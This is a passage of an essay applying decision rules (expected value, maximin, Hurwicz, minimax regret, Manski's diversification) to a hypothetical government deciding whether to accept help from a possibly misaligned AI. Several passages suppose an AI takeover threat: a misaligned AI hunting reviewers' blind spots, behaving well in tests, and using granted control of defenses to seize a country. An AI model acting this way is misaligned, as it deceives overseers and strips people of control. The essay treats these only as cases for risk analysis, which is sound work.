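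On the same scale, with defeat at 0 and victory at 1, losing control scores about −0.67 in the base table and about −17 if its score in the table is changed to −1,000. A state would race with the first value and pause with the second, whatever its rival did. The model also shows a limit of the base table, where refusing scores a safe 40 only because the rival is human and wins without a dangerous AI.

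### Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the fullest recent argument of this form, though about a different choice. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks whether humanity should launch superintelligence at all. His simplest model includes no rival, and people escape ordinary death from age and disease by launching. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

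People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This is the break-even formula with *V* = 1,400, *D* = 40 and *L* = 0.

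The threshold is much lower if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives. It rises again if life after the launch is also better, as these figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

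The 97% threshold is sensitive to Bostrom's assumption that a year of life in the 31st century is worth as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom also tries, the threshold falls to about 44%. In many of Bostrom's later models, which allow safety to improve over time, a short pause before deployment comes out best.

All these figures count only people who are already alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this striking because Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's explicit statement of the restriction a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. Bostrom does write that the analysis "does not on its own imply" particular policies. In the online discussion of the paper, he defended working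 out what follows from one moral view at a time, and argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Another participant replied that caring less about future people is still very different from being indifferent to extinction.

The result depends heavily on the restriction. Suppose that humanity would have a long future if the launch succeeded or if it never happened, and that this future is worth *F* years of life for each person now alive. Adding *F* to both *V* and *D* changes the threshold to 1,360/(1,400 + *F*). An *F* of only about 26,000 years, or some 350 future lives of ordinary length per living person, lowers the threshold from 97% to 5%. Outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, would also lower it, because they would make *L* negative even for people alive today.

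Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their actual preferences. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that telling them they are confused about what they want would be paternalistic. He would require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The same objection applies to the group in the base table. The table's scores measure how good each result is for the group, but an AI that permanently took control would take it from everyone, including people who had no part in the contest.

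Another critic cited a footnote where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under the model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people for certain to extend the lives of the other 3% to 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Most people would find that monstrous. The critic added that anyone who cares about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is even worse than this certain killing, because the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

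Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He said that it leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed, and that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress. Some people also care about unequal outcomes, even when a lottery gives everyone the same chance.

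These replies seem right about the killing, but if average life-years miss what is wrong with the massacre, they may also miss what is wrong with the gamble. The problem is more with how Bostrom's simple model scores outcomes than with expected value itself. A group could score extinction far below 0, or count a deliberate massacre as worse than an accident with the same death toll, and still maximize expected value. It would get a different threshold, and there would be no neutral way to show that its scores were right.

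### Fifty-fifty by default

A group that must maximize expected value but has no idea how likely misalignment is might assign it a probability of 50%. The *principle of insufficient reason*, which goes back to Jacob Bernoulli and Pierre-Simon Laplace, says that people should treat all possible states as equally likely when they have no information about which is true. In the base table, a 50% probability gives expected values of 50 for accepting, 52.5 for limited help and 40 for refusing, so limited help is narrowly the best option.

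The usual objection to assigning equal probabilities is that the answer depends on how the columns are drawn, even when the group has learned nothing new about the AI. The left-hand column of the base table contains both AIs that share the group's goals and AIs with odd goals that would still help faithfully. Splitting it in two leaves the payoffs unchanged but creates three states, each with a probability of one third. Accepting is then worth 66.7 and limited help 58.3, so the group should accept. If the group instead splits the right-hand column into AIs that would seize power at once and AIs that would wait, the probability of misalignment rises to two thirds. Limited help is then best at 46.7, followed by refusing at 40 and accepting at 33.3.

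Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this objection proves too much, because every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities has the same problem. His proof needs only three options and three states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

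Suppose that splitting a state into duplicates makes no difference. States 2 and 3 are duplicates for A and B, so merging them leaves a choice between (2, 1) and (1, 2). With no reason to think either state more likely, A and B must be equally good. B and C are also equally good, because swapping states 1 and 3 turns one into the other. So A and C are equally good. But C dominates A, because it is at least as good in every state and better in state 2.

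The proof's assumptions can't all hold. It also assumes that adding an option to the menu doesn't change how the others compare, and that two options that are each equal to B are equal to each other. Gustafsson thinks we should drop the assumption about splitting states. He claims that critics can't hold the arbitrary choice of columns against the fifty-fifty rule alone, not that dropping the assumption makes the choice any less arbitrary. Someone who would rather give up one of the other assumptions can still object to the fifty-fifty rule.

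The economist Hans-Werner Sinn's *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason* (1980) defends the principle more directly, by showing that two of the axioms behind expected-value maximization imply it. Someone who accepts these axioms and knows the possible states, but has no information about how plausible each one is, must act as if all the states had the same known probability. So a follower of Savage has less freedom in assigning probabilities under complete ignorance than it first seemed.

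However, the group's evidence about the AI gives it at least some reason to think one column more plausible than the other. Setting the probability at exactly 50% would ignore that evidence, and on the full menu 50% is only four percentage points from the probability at which accepting becomes the better choice.

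## Maximin and the precautionary principle

A group that trusts no figure for the probability of misalignment, not even fifty-fifty, can use *maximin*, a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities. Abraham Wald introduced it into statistics around 1940, and the name is short for "maximizing the minimum."

### The rule applied to the table

For each option, the group finds the lowest payoff in its row, which Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, calls the option's *security level*. It then takes the option with the highest security level. With *w*(*c*, *s*) again standing for the value of option *c* in state *s*, the group looks for

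max over *c* of [ min over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*) ]

In the base table, the security levels are 0 for accepting, 35 for limited help and 40 for refusing, so the group refuses on both the two-option menu and the full one.

Maximin requires the group to agree on less than expected value does. It needs only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out. The ministers can therefore use it even if they disagree about whether defeat is worth 40 or 90, provided they agree that defeat is better than losing control and better than taking advice from a treacherous AI.

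The drawback of maximin is that it uses only the worst payoff of each option. If victory were worth 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability would rise from 60% to 99.6%, but a group using maximin would still refuse. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this complaint in 1951, with a table that Sniedovich reproduces. One action yields 100 or 0 and the other always yields 1, as in the two-option menu if defeat were worth 1 instead of 40. Maximin selects the certain 1. Arrow thought it unreasonable to let a small gain in one state outweigh a large possible gain in the other, and he added that no accumulation of observations would change the choice. Likewise, years of faithful service by the AI would not change the group's choice unless that record ruled out misalignment completely.

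The choice does depend on whether defeat or loss of control ranks as worse. If the only options are to refuse or accept, a minister who scores defeat at 1 has to refuse and one who scores it at −1 has to accept, although the two hardly disagree. If limited help is also an option, the result depends on what its score of 35 represents. If it represents a one-in-eight chance of losing control and ordinary defeat otherwise, the worst case for limited help always falls between those for refusing and accepting. Maximin then never picks limited help, and switches from refusing to accepting when the score for defeat drops below 0. If the 35 is a fixed score for bad advice, maximin picks limited help once the score for defeat drops below 35.

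According to Sniedovich, the only reason Wald gave for the rule was that minimizing the maximum risk is reasonable when uncertainty is so severe. Leonard Savage was enthusiastic at first, calling it in 1951 the only rule of comparable generality since Bayes's, but ten years later he described it as "an acknowledged failure" for statistics. The rule remains very common in engineering and operations research. Sniedovich considers it an ad hoc recipe, so he thinks anyone who uses it has to justify it, either for the case at hand or from axioms.

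### Rawls's conditions

The best-known justification for using maximin in particular cases comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it to argue for principles of justice that people would choose without knowing their own place in society. He called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances and didn't think it was a good rule in general. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's description of those circumstances to make the *precautionary principle* more precise.

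That principle is roughly "better safe than sorry", and official documents state it in different ways. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Neither is much help to a group with a serious harm on each side of its choice. Gardiner's version recommends maximin when three conditions hold:

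- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner's example, which Sunstein quotes, is a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. The extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot, so the cautious choice looks right. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic, so that far-fetched disasters don't paralyze people. Sunstein points out that this requirement fits awkwardly with a rule meant to avoid probabilities, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic is already a rough judgment about how likely it is.

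The group's situation fits most of these conditions well. The threat is credible, there are no reliable probabilities by assumption, and permanent loss of control is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. But the situation does not fit well with the condition of caring little for further gains. Refusing guarantees the group 40 points, and a faithful AI would add 60, more than the 40 it stands to lose. Gardiner's second gamble would resemble this choice only if it guaranteed a severe beating.

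The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the guaranteed minimum has to be acceptable in itself. Defeat would hardly be acceptable to a country that expects occupation, and certainly not to one that expects a massacre. The condition is much easier to meet if the rival is mild. Suppose defeat means only a loss of markets and influence, and scores 95. The group then has little to gain from the AI, and maximin seems sensible. But the break-even probability also falls to 5%, so a group that used expected value would refuse too, unless it was very confident in the AI.

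On another reading of the condition, which the encyclopedia attributes to Aldred, some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The group could then want victory desperately and still satisfy the condition, provided it thinks that no victory over other humans could make up for losing control forever. This position is coherent but demanding. It would also rule out limited help if checked advice carried a one-in-eight chance of a takeover, and it gives no guidance if defeat is another outcome that nothing can outweigh.

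Some philosophers have tried to formulate the precautionary principle as a rule that compares the likelihood of catastrophes without assigning them numerical probabilities. Martin Peterson showed in 2006 that such rules conflict with other plausible principles, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) extends his results. Under one version of the rule, an option is unacceptable if it is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, and if two options are equally likely to do so, neither is the only acceptable choice. If two plans carry the same chance of losing control, but one makes victory more likely and defeat less likely, the rule permits both, though surely the group should take the plan with the better chance of victory.

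Defenders had replied that Peterson assumed people can compare every pair of likelihoods and every pair of outcomes, while precaution is meant for cases where they can't. Stewart proves the conflict without those assumptions. Stewart allows that a defender might drop the clause about equally likely catastrophes and let other considerations decide between such plans, but also generalizes a second result of Peterson's, for a version of the principle without that clause.

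### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, starting with what he thinks is the weakest.

One objection to maximin is that it may be trivial. If the group could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, it wouldn't need a theory to justify paying. Sunstein replies that real precautions usually require larger sacrifices. Eliminating the worst cases from AI, for instance, would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The interesting question is therefore whether to follow maximin when it requires large sacrifices, which means dropping the condition that the group cares little for gains. The group faces this question too, so triviality isn't the problem with using maximin here. But without that condition, maximin loses the justification that Rawls and Gardiner gave it.

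Economists objected to Rawls's use of maximin, arguing that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow it. Even when the stakes are great, people may well accept a somewhat worse worst case for a chance at much larger gains. Sunstein imagines a choice between two options. The first has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of something terrible. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favors the second because its worst outcome is slightly better, which seems absurd.

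He replies that the example cheats by including probabilities. Under pure uncertainty nobody knows that the terrible outcome has a 0.0001% chance, so choosing the safer floor reveals no extreme attitude to risk. This seems right, but he concedes that the objection can succeed when people know the probability within bounds. If the group's evidence put misalignment between 1% and 5%, accepting would be worth at least 95 on average, and maximin would still have the group settle for 40. (Taking the worst probability in the range, instead of the worst state, would avoid this.)

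Friedman objects that uncertainty doesn't exist, and Sunstein answers with the example of his dogs. If Sunstein's answer works, the charge that maximin implies infinite risk aversion loses its main support in cases of pure uncertainty.

He gives most weight to the objection that pure uncertainty is rare, and he largely accepts it. He replies only that exotic cases do arise and that people face some of them now. This objection is the most damaging of the four for the group, because the group has poor but not worthless evidence about the AI, and maximin treats a 5% chance of misalignment the same as a 95% chance.

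Sunstein settles on two questions that a chooser can often answer without probabilities, namely how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what the chooser loses by following maximin. He compares an option whose best and worst outcomes are 10 and −5 with one whose best and worst outcomes are 15 and −6. Maximin favors the first because its worst outcome is better. That is a poor reason to choose it if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10, but maximin is far more attractive if that one-point difference in the worst case is a matter of life and death.

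These questions require scores and not just a ranking, so the group loses one of the rule's advantages. In the base table they give different answers for the two kinds of help:

| Choice | Protection in the worst case | Gain given up if the AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse instead of Accept | 40 | 60 |
| Refuse instead of Limited help | 5 | 30 |

Turning down full help is at least defensible, since it protects the group from an outcome much worse than defeat. Turning down limited help looks like a mistake. When two options have roughly equal downsides, Sunstein would choose the one with the far better upside. Limited help scores 35 at worst, close to the 40 for refusing it, and 70 at best. The exception is a group for which the five-point difference reflects a real chance of losing control, and which scores losing control far below 0.

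Sunstein also worries that maximin could exhaust a society's budget. Suppose a country faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many ordinary disasters, some of them 90% likely. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the likely disasters. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He doesn't claim to have proved that maximin is either irrational or required.

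### Does a hostile AI justify assuming the worst?

Another defense of maximin compares the decision to a game in which the group moves first and an opponent who has seen the move picks the state that hurts the group most. Sniedovich presents Wald's rule this way, with Nature as the opponent. Arrow objected that Nature has no motive to reduce anyone's gains. A misaligned AI does have a motive that conflicts with the group's, so assuming the worst might seem more appropriate here than with floods or earthquakes.

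But as long as the terms of the offer stay fixed, the AI doesn't become misaligned in response to the group's decision. The group doesn't know which column it is in, but no opponent picks the column after seeing what the group decides.

A misaligned AI, however, can choose its actions based on the powers it has and what the checkers tend to miss. This is a good reason to be pessimistic about the numbers in the right-hand column, but not to assume that column is the true one.

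Pessimism of this kind mainly affects limited help, since full help from a misaligned AI already scores 0. Suppose the group estimated a one-in-eight chance of a takeover by counting how often its reviewers miss honest mistakes. An AI looking for their blind spots would probably get past them more often than honest mistakes do. If it succeeded one time in four, limited help from it would score 30 instead of 35, and refusing would have the higher expected value once misalignment was more than 75% likely, instead of 86%. If it could always get past the reviewers, limited help would score 70 from an aligned AI and 0 from a misaligned one. Accepting full help, at 100 and 0, would then dominate limited help, leaving the group to choose between accepting and refusing.

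A misaligned AI may also choose to behave well in tests. This is a reason to raise the upper bound on the probability of misalignment, but not to treat misalignment as certain.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, whom Sniedovich quotes, use a malevolent Nature more modestly, as a device for finding out how badly each option could perform. They don't assume that anything actually intends to harm the chooser. Sniedovich agrees that such lower bounds can be useful but asks how someone who has them should decide which option is best. The group would want to know that limited help can leave it only five points worse off than refusing, but knowing this doesn't commit it to refusing.

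### Many small acceptances

So far the group has faced one large decision, but in practice it might hand over power in pieces, starting with some network defense, then logistics, then weapons design. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh describes a problem for precaution in such cases, drawn from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. A precautionary principle usually applies only when the harm is likely enough and serious enough, but it doesn't specify whether to test each choice separately or the whole series together.

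Suppose the group refuses anything that adds more than five percentage points to the risk of losing control. Suppose also that the AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned (the group wouldn't really know this number), and that each of ten new powers would raise a misaligned AI's chance of taking over by ten points. Each power then adds two points to the overall risk, so the group can approve all ten, even though together they add 20 points, four times the limit.

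Keeping a running total would help only if the group could say exactly where the limit was. Vredenburgh, following Thoma, argues that the limit is probably vague, so even a group that knows it is close can tell itself that one more step makes no difference. The group also can't look for a choice that passes at every scope, because different scopes give conflicting verdicts. Precaution may even favor granting one more power when that power is considered alone, since it brings a large benefit for little risk, but the powers call for caution when considered together. Vredenburgh expects the scope politicians use to depend on culture and their time horizons, and the record on climate change makes her pessimistic about the result.

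Plain maximin is much less vulnerable to this. With a misaligned AI, the first new power would bring a 10% chance of a takeover and ordinary defeat otherwise, for a score of 36. That is below 40, so the group would not grant even the first power. The problem arises when people make maximin less extreme by adding thresholds, so that it ignores dangers that are too unlikely or too small. A group that wants those thresholds could apply them to the whole set of powers it might eventually grant, just as the base table treats Accept as a single decision about full help.

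### Between the worst case and the best

Other modifications keep some concern for the worst case without letting it decide everything. In 1952 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed limiting how far an option's worst case may fall below maximin's guarantee, then choosing the option within that limit that has the best average result, using a guess at the probabilities. If the group allows a sacrifice of five points, an option's worst case must be at least 35, which rules out accepting but permits limited help. The group then takes limited help unless it puts the probability of misalignment above 86%. A poor guess does less damage than it would under expected value alone, because the limit excludes the most dangerous option. The group chooses the size of the allowance, and with an allowance of four points it would have to refuse.

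Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, propose measuring each payoff by its margin over the worst option in the same column. They illustrate the rule with hunters running from a bear, each of whom needs only to outrun someone else. If the AI is aligned, the margins are 60 for accepting, 30 for limited help and 0 for refusing. If it is misaligned, they are 0, 35 and 40. Limited help wins because its minimum margin is 30, while the other two options have a minimum of 0. The rule makes sense for hunters and for contestants who want to avoid elimination, but it is hard to see why a country should care about its margin over a choice it didn't make. The result also depends on which other options are available. Without limited help, accepting and refusing tie at 0.

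The most familiar compromise is the one that Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, proposed in 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains it and the reasoning behind it. The group chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each option the score

α × (best case) + (1 − α) × (worst case)

A weight of 0 gives maximin, and a weight of 1 gives *maximax*, which ranks options only by their best case and so favors accepting. In the base table, the scores are 100α for accepting, 35 + 35α for limited help and 40 for refusing. The group should therefore accept if α is above about 0.54, refuse if it is below about 0.14, and take limited help in between. On the two-option menu, it should accept if α is above 0.4.

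These values are the earlier break-even probabilities subtracted from one (1 − 0.46 = 0.54 and 1 − 0.86 = 0.14). No option in the table does better with a misaligned AI than with an aligned one, so giving the best case a weight of α leads to the same calculation as giving alignment a probability of α. But a probability is a belief about the AI, which evidence can correct, while Hurwicz's weight reflects how optimistic the group wants to be. If one minister prefers a weight of 0.3 and another prefers 0.6, no test of the AI could show that either is mistaken.

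With more than two columns, the Hurwicz rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Suppose the group separates misaligned AIs that would succeed in taking over from those that would try and fail. If full help scores 100 with a faithful AI and 0 with one that takes over, its Hurwicz score is the same whether it scores 10 or 90 with one that tries and fails.

Hurwicz argued for ignoring the outcomes between an option's worst and best, using assumptions much like those in Gustafsson's proof about splitting states. If merging duplicate states and reordering states make no difference, an option that scores 0, 0 and 100 in three states is as good as one that scores 0, 100 and 100. An option in between, such as one that scores 0, 60 and 100, must then be as good as both.

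But (0, 100, 100) dominates (0, 0, 100), so the argument runs into the same contradiction as Gustafsson's proof. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* concludes that looking only at the extremes is too restrictive. A commenter on the post argued more generally that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weight the cases in the middle.

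## Minimax regret

A group using maximin looks only at the payoffs in each option's own row. A group using *minimax regret* compares each payoff with the best one in the same column to see how much it would lose by choosing wrongly. Gulko and Leung instead propose comparing each payoff with the worst one in its column.

### The regret table

If the AI is aligned, accepting yields the best result, 100. Limited help yields 70, a regret of 30, and refusing yields 40, a regret of 60. If the AI is misaligned, refusing yields the best result, 40, so accepting has a regret of 40 and limited help a regret of 5.

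| | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Limited help | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Refuse | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The group takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. In symbols, it looks for

min over *c* of max over *s* of [ max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*) ]

On the full menu this is limited help. On the two-option menu it is accepting, where maximin would have the group refuse.

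The two rules differ because maximin ignores a victory that the group gives up. Under minimax regret, the forgone victory counts as a loss of 60, more than the 40 that a treacherous AI would cost. (Regret here is a measurement, not an emotion. A group that refuses a faithful AI may never learn that it could have won, but its regret is still 60.)

The ministers therefore have to agree on the sizes of the payoffs, not only on their ranking. On the two-option menu, the group accepts if it scores defeat closer to loss of control than to victory. If loss of control scored −20 instead of 0, accepting and refusing would tie, and at any lower score the group would refuse. On the full menu, if loss of control scores −1,000, the group still chooses limited help if that option's score of 35 reflects only bad advice. If the 35 includes a one-in-eight chance of a takeover, limited help's score falls to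 −90 and its largest regret rises to 130, so the group refuses.

Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that minimax regret has an advantage over maximin, because a disaster the group can do little about hardly affects the choice. Suppose the group adds a column for a plague that ruins the country whatever the group decides, with payoffs of −50 for accepting, −51 for limited help and −52 for refusing. Every option's worst payoff is now in that column, so a group using maximin would accept the AI's help because of a one-point difference. The largest regret in the column is only 2, so a group using minimax regret would still take limited help.

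Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 with the version of maximin for costs and 0.329 with minimax regret. Minimax regret came close to the best possible average, 0.325, which results from always choosing the option with the lowest average cost. But the comparison favors minimax regret because the scenarios were equally likely.

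### A hidden fifty-fifty

With two options and two states, minimax regret always gives the same choice as maximizing expected value with a 50% probability on each state. Let *g* be the gain from accepting rather than refusing if the AI is aligned, and *l* the loss if it is misaligned. In the base table, *g* is 60 and *l* is 40.

- Accepting has no regret if the AI is aligned and a regret of *l* if it is misaligned, so its largest regret is *l*.
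- Refusing has a regret of *g* if the AI is aligned and none if it is misaligned, so its largest regret is *g*.
- Under minimax regret, the group therefore accepts when *l* is smaller than *g*.
- At a 50% probability of misalignment, accepting is worth ½*g* − ½*l* more than refusing on average, which is positive when *l* is smaller than *g*.

The proof works for any payoffs, as long as each option is better in one of the two states.

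Nobody has to supply a probability under minimax regret, but on the two-option menu the group makes the same choice as if it had assumed a 50% probability of misalignment. This weakens the claim that the rule needs no probabilities. Suppose the group's evidence puts the probability of misalignment between 70% and 90%. Refusing is the better choice throughout that range, because the break-even probability is 60%, yet under minimax regret the group accepts. A minister who thinks it arbitrary to assume 50% should be uneasy about minimax regret too.

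The rule still differs from assigning equal probabilities by default. Splitting a column into two identical ones changes the answer under equal probabilities but leaves every option's largest regret unchanged. The match with 50% can also fail once there are three options. If limited help scored 65 when the AI is aligned and 10 when it is misaligned, its regrets would be 35 and 30, and minimax regret would still favor it over accepting, whose largest regret is 40. But no probability of misalignment would make it the best option on average. Accepting beats it when that probability is below 78%, and refusing beats it above 45%. Even a coin toss between accepting and refusing, which averages 70 and 20, is better in both columns. Anderson and Zachary construct a similar case with three scenarios.

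So minimax regret is not always equivalent to acting on some hidden belief about the AI. This is only partly an advantage, because choices that no belief would support are hard to defend in any other way.

### An option that changes the choice without being chosen

Suppose someone proposes that the group expose the AI and shut it down. If the AI is aligned, the group has destroyed an ally and alarmed its own people, for a score of 20. If the AI is misaligned, the evidence frightens the rival into a truce, for a score of 90. Adding this option to the two-option menu raises the best available result in the right-hand column from 40 to 90:

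| | Payoffs (aligned / misaligned) | Regrets (aligned / misaligned) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100 / 0 | 0 / 90 | 90 |
| Refuse | 40 / 40 | 60 / 50 | 60 |
| Expose | 20 / 90 | 80 / 0 | 80 |

The group was going to accept, but now it refuses, even though it doesn't choose the new option and nothing about accepting or refusing has changed.

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret lets an undesirable option influence the choice among the others, which he thought very serious. This violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice unless the group chooses the new option. Zachary (2016) notes in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* that neither expected value nor maximin has this problem. Under maximin, the group refuses with or without Expose. Under expected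 value, Expose can replace the group's earlier choice but can't make it switch from accepting to refusing.

A new option can cause such a switch only if it would be the best choice in some column, because otherwise it doesn't affect the regrets of the others. Limited help is never the best choice, so adding it can't change how accepting compares with refusing. Gulko and Leung note that adding a dominated option can't change the choice either. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats the wider failure as well known and assumes only a weaker condition of this kind.

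Even so, someone who controls the list of options can often control the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some scenario, adding a suitable new option will make the original one the choice. They worry about firms that propose projects to a public planner, but an official could manipulate the group in the same way. On the full menu, Expose makes no difference at first, because the largest regret is 55 for limited help and 60 for refusing. If an official who opposes any deal persuaded colleagues to score the truce at 96 instead of 90, the largest regret of limited help would rise to 61, and the group would refuse.

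The economist Charles Manski defends the rule in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (2008), replying that Chernoff reported an intuition without showing that the rule leads to worse results. Manski argues that a chooser wants to do well in the situation she is actually in, so it shouldn't matter to her whether her choice is consistent with what she would have chosen from a different set of options. On this view, regret should depend on what was possible. If exposing the AI would have brought a truce, accepting help from a treacherous AI was a worse mistake than it would otherwise have been.

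The defense explains why accepting looks worse once exposure is possible, but not why the group should now prefer refusing. If the AI is misaligned, refusing also forgoes the truce, and adding Expose raises the regret of both options by 50 points. Refusing is still better than accepting by 40 points in that case, and accepting is still better by 60 if the AI is aligned.

Refusing is also a strange choice on the new menu, because no probability of misalignment gives it the highest expected value. Accepting has the highest if misalignment is less than about 47% likely, and exposing does if it is more likely. Tossing a coin to choose between accepting and exposing would average 60 in one column and 45 in the other, better than refusing in both. Manski could still call refusal rational, because he rules out only dominated options, and no single option on the menu dominates refusing.

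His defense also assumes that the group knows all its options, but in practice it has probably overlooked some. The group accepts the AI's help if nobody thinks of exposing the AI and refuses it if somebody does, so its choice between accepting and refusing depends on whether it thought of a third option.

### Manski's case for the rule

Manski argues for minimax regret on the ground that an option's largest regret measures how much the chooser could lose through ignorance. *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (Manski 2023) calls a decision with a small maximum regret "uniformly near optimal" because it is close to the best choice whatever the truth turns out to be. If the group takes limited help, it is sure to come within 30 points of the best it could have done. It may fall 40 points short if it accepts in full, and 60 if it refuses.

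Thirty points is a fairly large loss on a 100-point scale that runs from loss of control to victory. The rule also gives a 30-point loss the same weight whether the group falls from victory or from defeat. Someone who thinks a fall from defeat is worse can object, but Manski would probably answer that the scores should already reflect this.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, contrasts minimax regret with the usual way of choosing between medical treatments. Doctors typically keep the existing treatment unless a trial gives strong evidence for a new one. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, but a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better. Manski sees no good reason for these percentages and objects that the convention ignores how much harm each mistake would do.

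A rule requiring the group to refuse help until someone proves the AI safe would have the same fault. Under minimax regret, the group compares the loss from trusting a misaligned AI (40 points) with the loss from turning away a faithful one (60 points). It also doesn't have to decide which theory of the AI is true before it acts, which could matter to a committee whose members will never agree on one.

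Since Manski considers expected value and maximin reasonable too, his case makes limited help a defensible choice without showing that the alternatives are mistakes.

### Splitting the choice

Manski uses the rule to argue for *diversification*. Suppose a health service must choose between two treatments for a large number of similar patients and doesn't know which is better. If it divides the patients between the two, some will certainly get the worse treatment, but the total harm can't be as large as if it gave everyone the same treatment and chose wrong.

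Let *M*(A) be the most that treatment A could turn out to be better than B, and *M*(B) the most that B could be better than A. To minimize the largest regret, the planner gives treatment A to the fraction

*M*(A) / [*M*(A) + *M*(B)]

of the patients and treatment B to the rest. The largest regret is then *M*(A) × *M*(B) / [*M*(A) + *M*(B)], a formula that appears in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). This is always lower than the planner could achieve by giving everyone the same treatment.

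In the base table, accepting is better by 60 if the AI is aligned and refusing is better by 40 if it is misaligned, so the group would accept 60% of the AI's help. If payoffs are proportional to the share it accepts, the group scores 76 if the AI is aligned (100 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4) and 16 if it is misaligned (0 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4). The regret is 24 in both cases, well below the maximum of 40 for accepting everything and below the 30 for limited help. Dividing the work between full and limited help, with about 38% under full help, would lower the largest regret to about 18.

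Sometimes a planner can't split people between treatments. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives the example of laws or norms that require equal treatment for everyone. The planner should then give everyone the treatment that would have had the larger share in a split, which again means accepting.

A group can also hedge when it can't divide an offer. Suppose it faces two separate rivals, the same AI offers help against each, and the payoffs add up. If the group considers each offer alone, the regrets are those of the two-option menu, so it accepts both. If it considers the offers together, its largest regret is 80 for accepting both, 120 for refusing both, and 60 for accepting just one, so it accepts one. Anderson and Zachary give an example of this kind with two investment projects. The group's choice depends on whether it considers the offers separately or together. Vredenburgh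 also raised this difficulty for precaution.

### Why a share of the power may be enough

Manski's simplest argument for splitting depends on conditions that medical treatment often meets. Each patient's result must depend only on her own treatment, and total welfare must change in proportion to the number of patients who get each treatment. He shows that splitting also minimizes the largest regret under some more complex measures of welfare, provided they change without sudden jumps.

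An AI's power may well jump past the share it was given. A misaligned AI that runs 60% of a country's defenses may be able to use them to seize the rest of the country, in which case the group scores 0 instead of 16. Splitting then has a regret of 40 if the AI is misaligned, the same as accepting everything. If the AI is aligned, splitting has a regret of 24 and accepting everything has none. Giving the AI all of the power therefore dominates giving it 60%.

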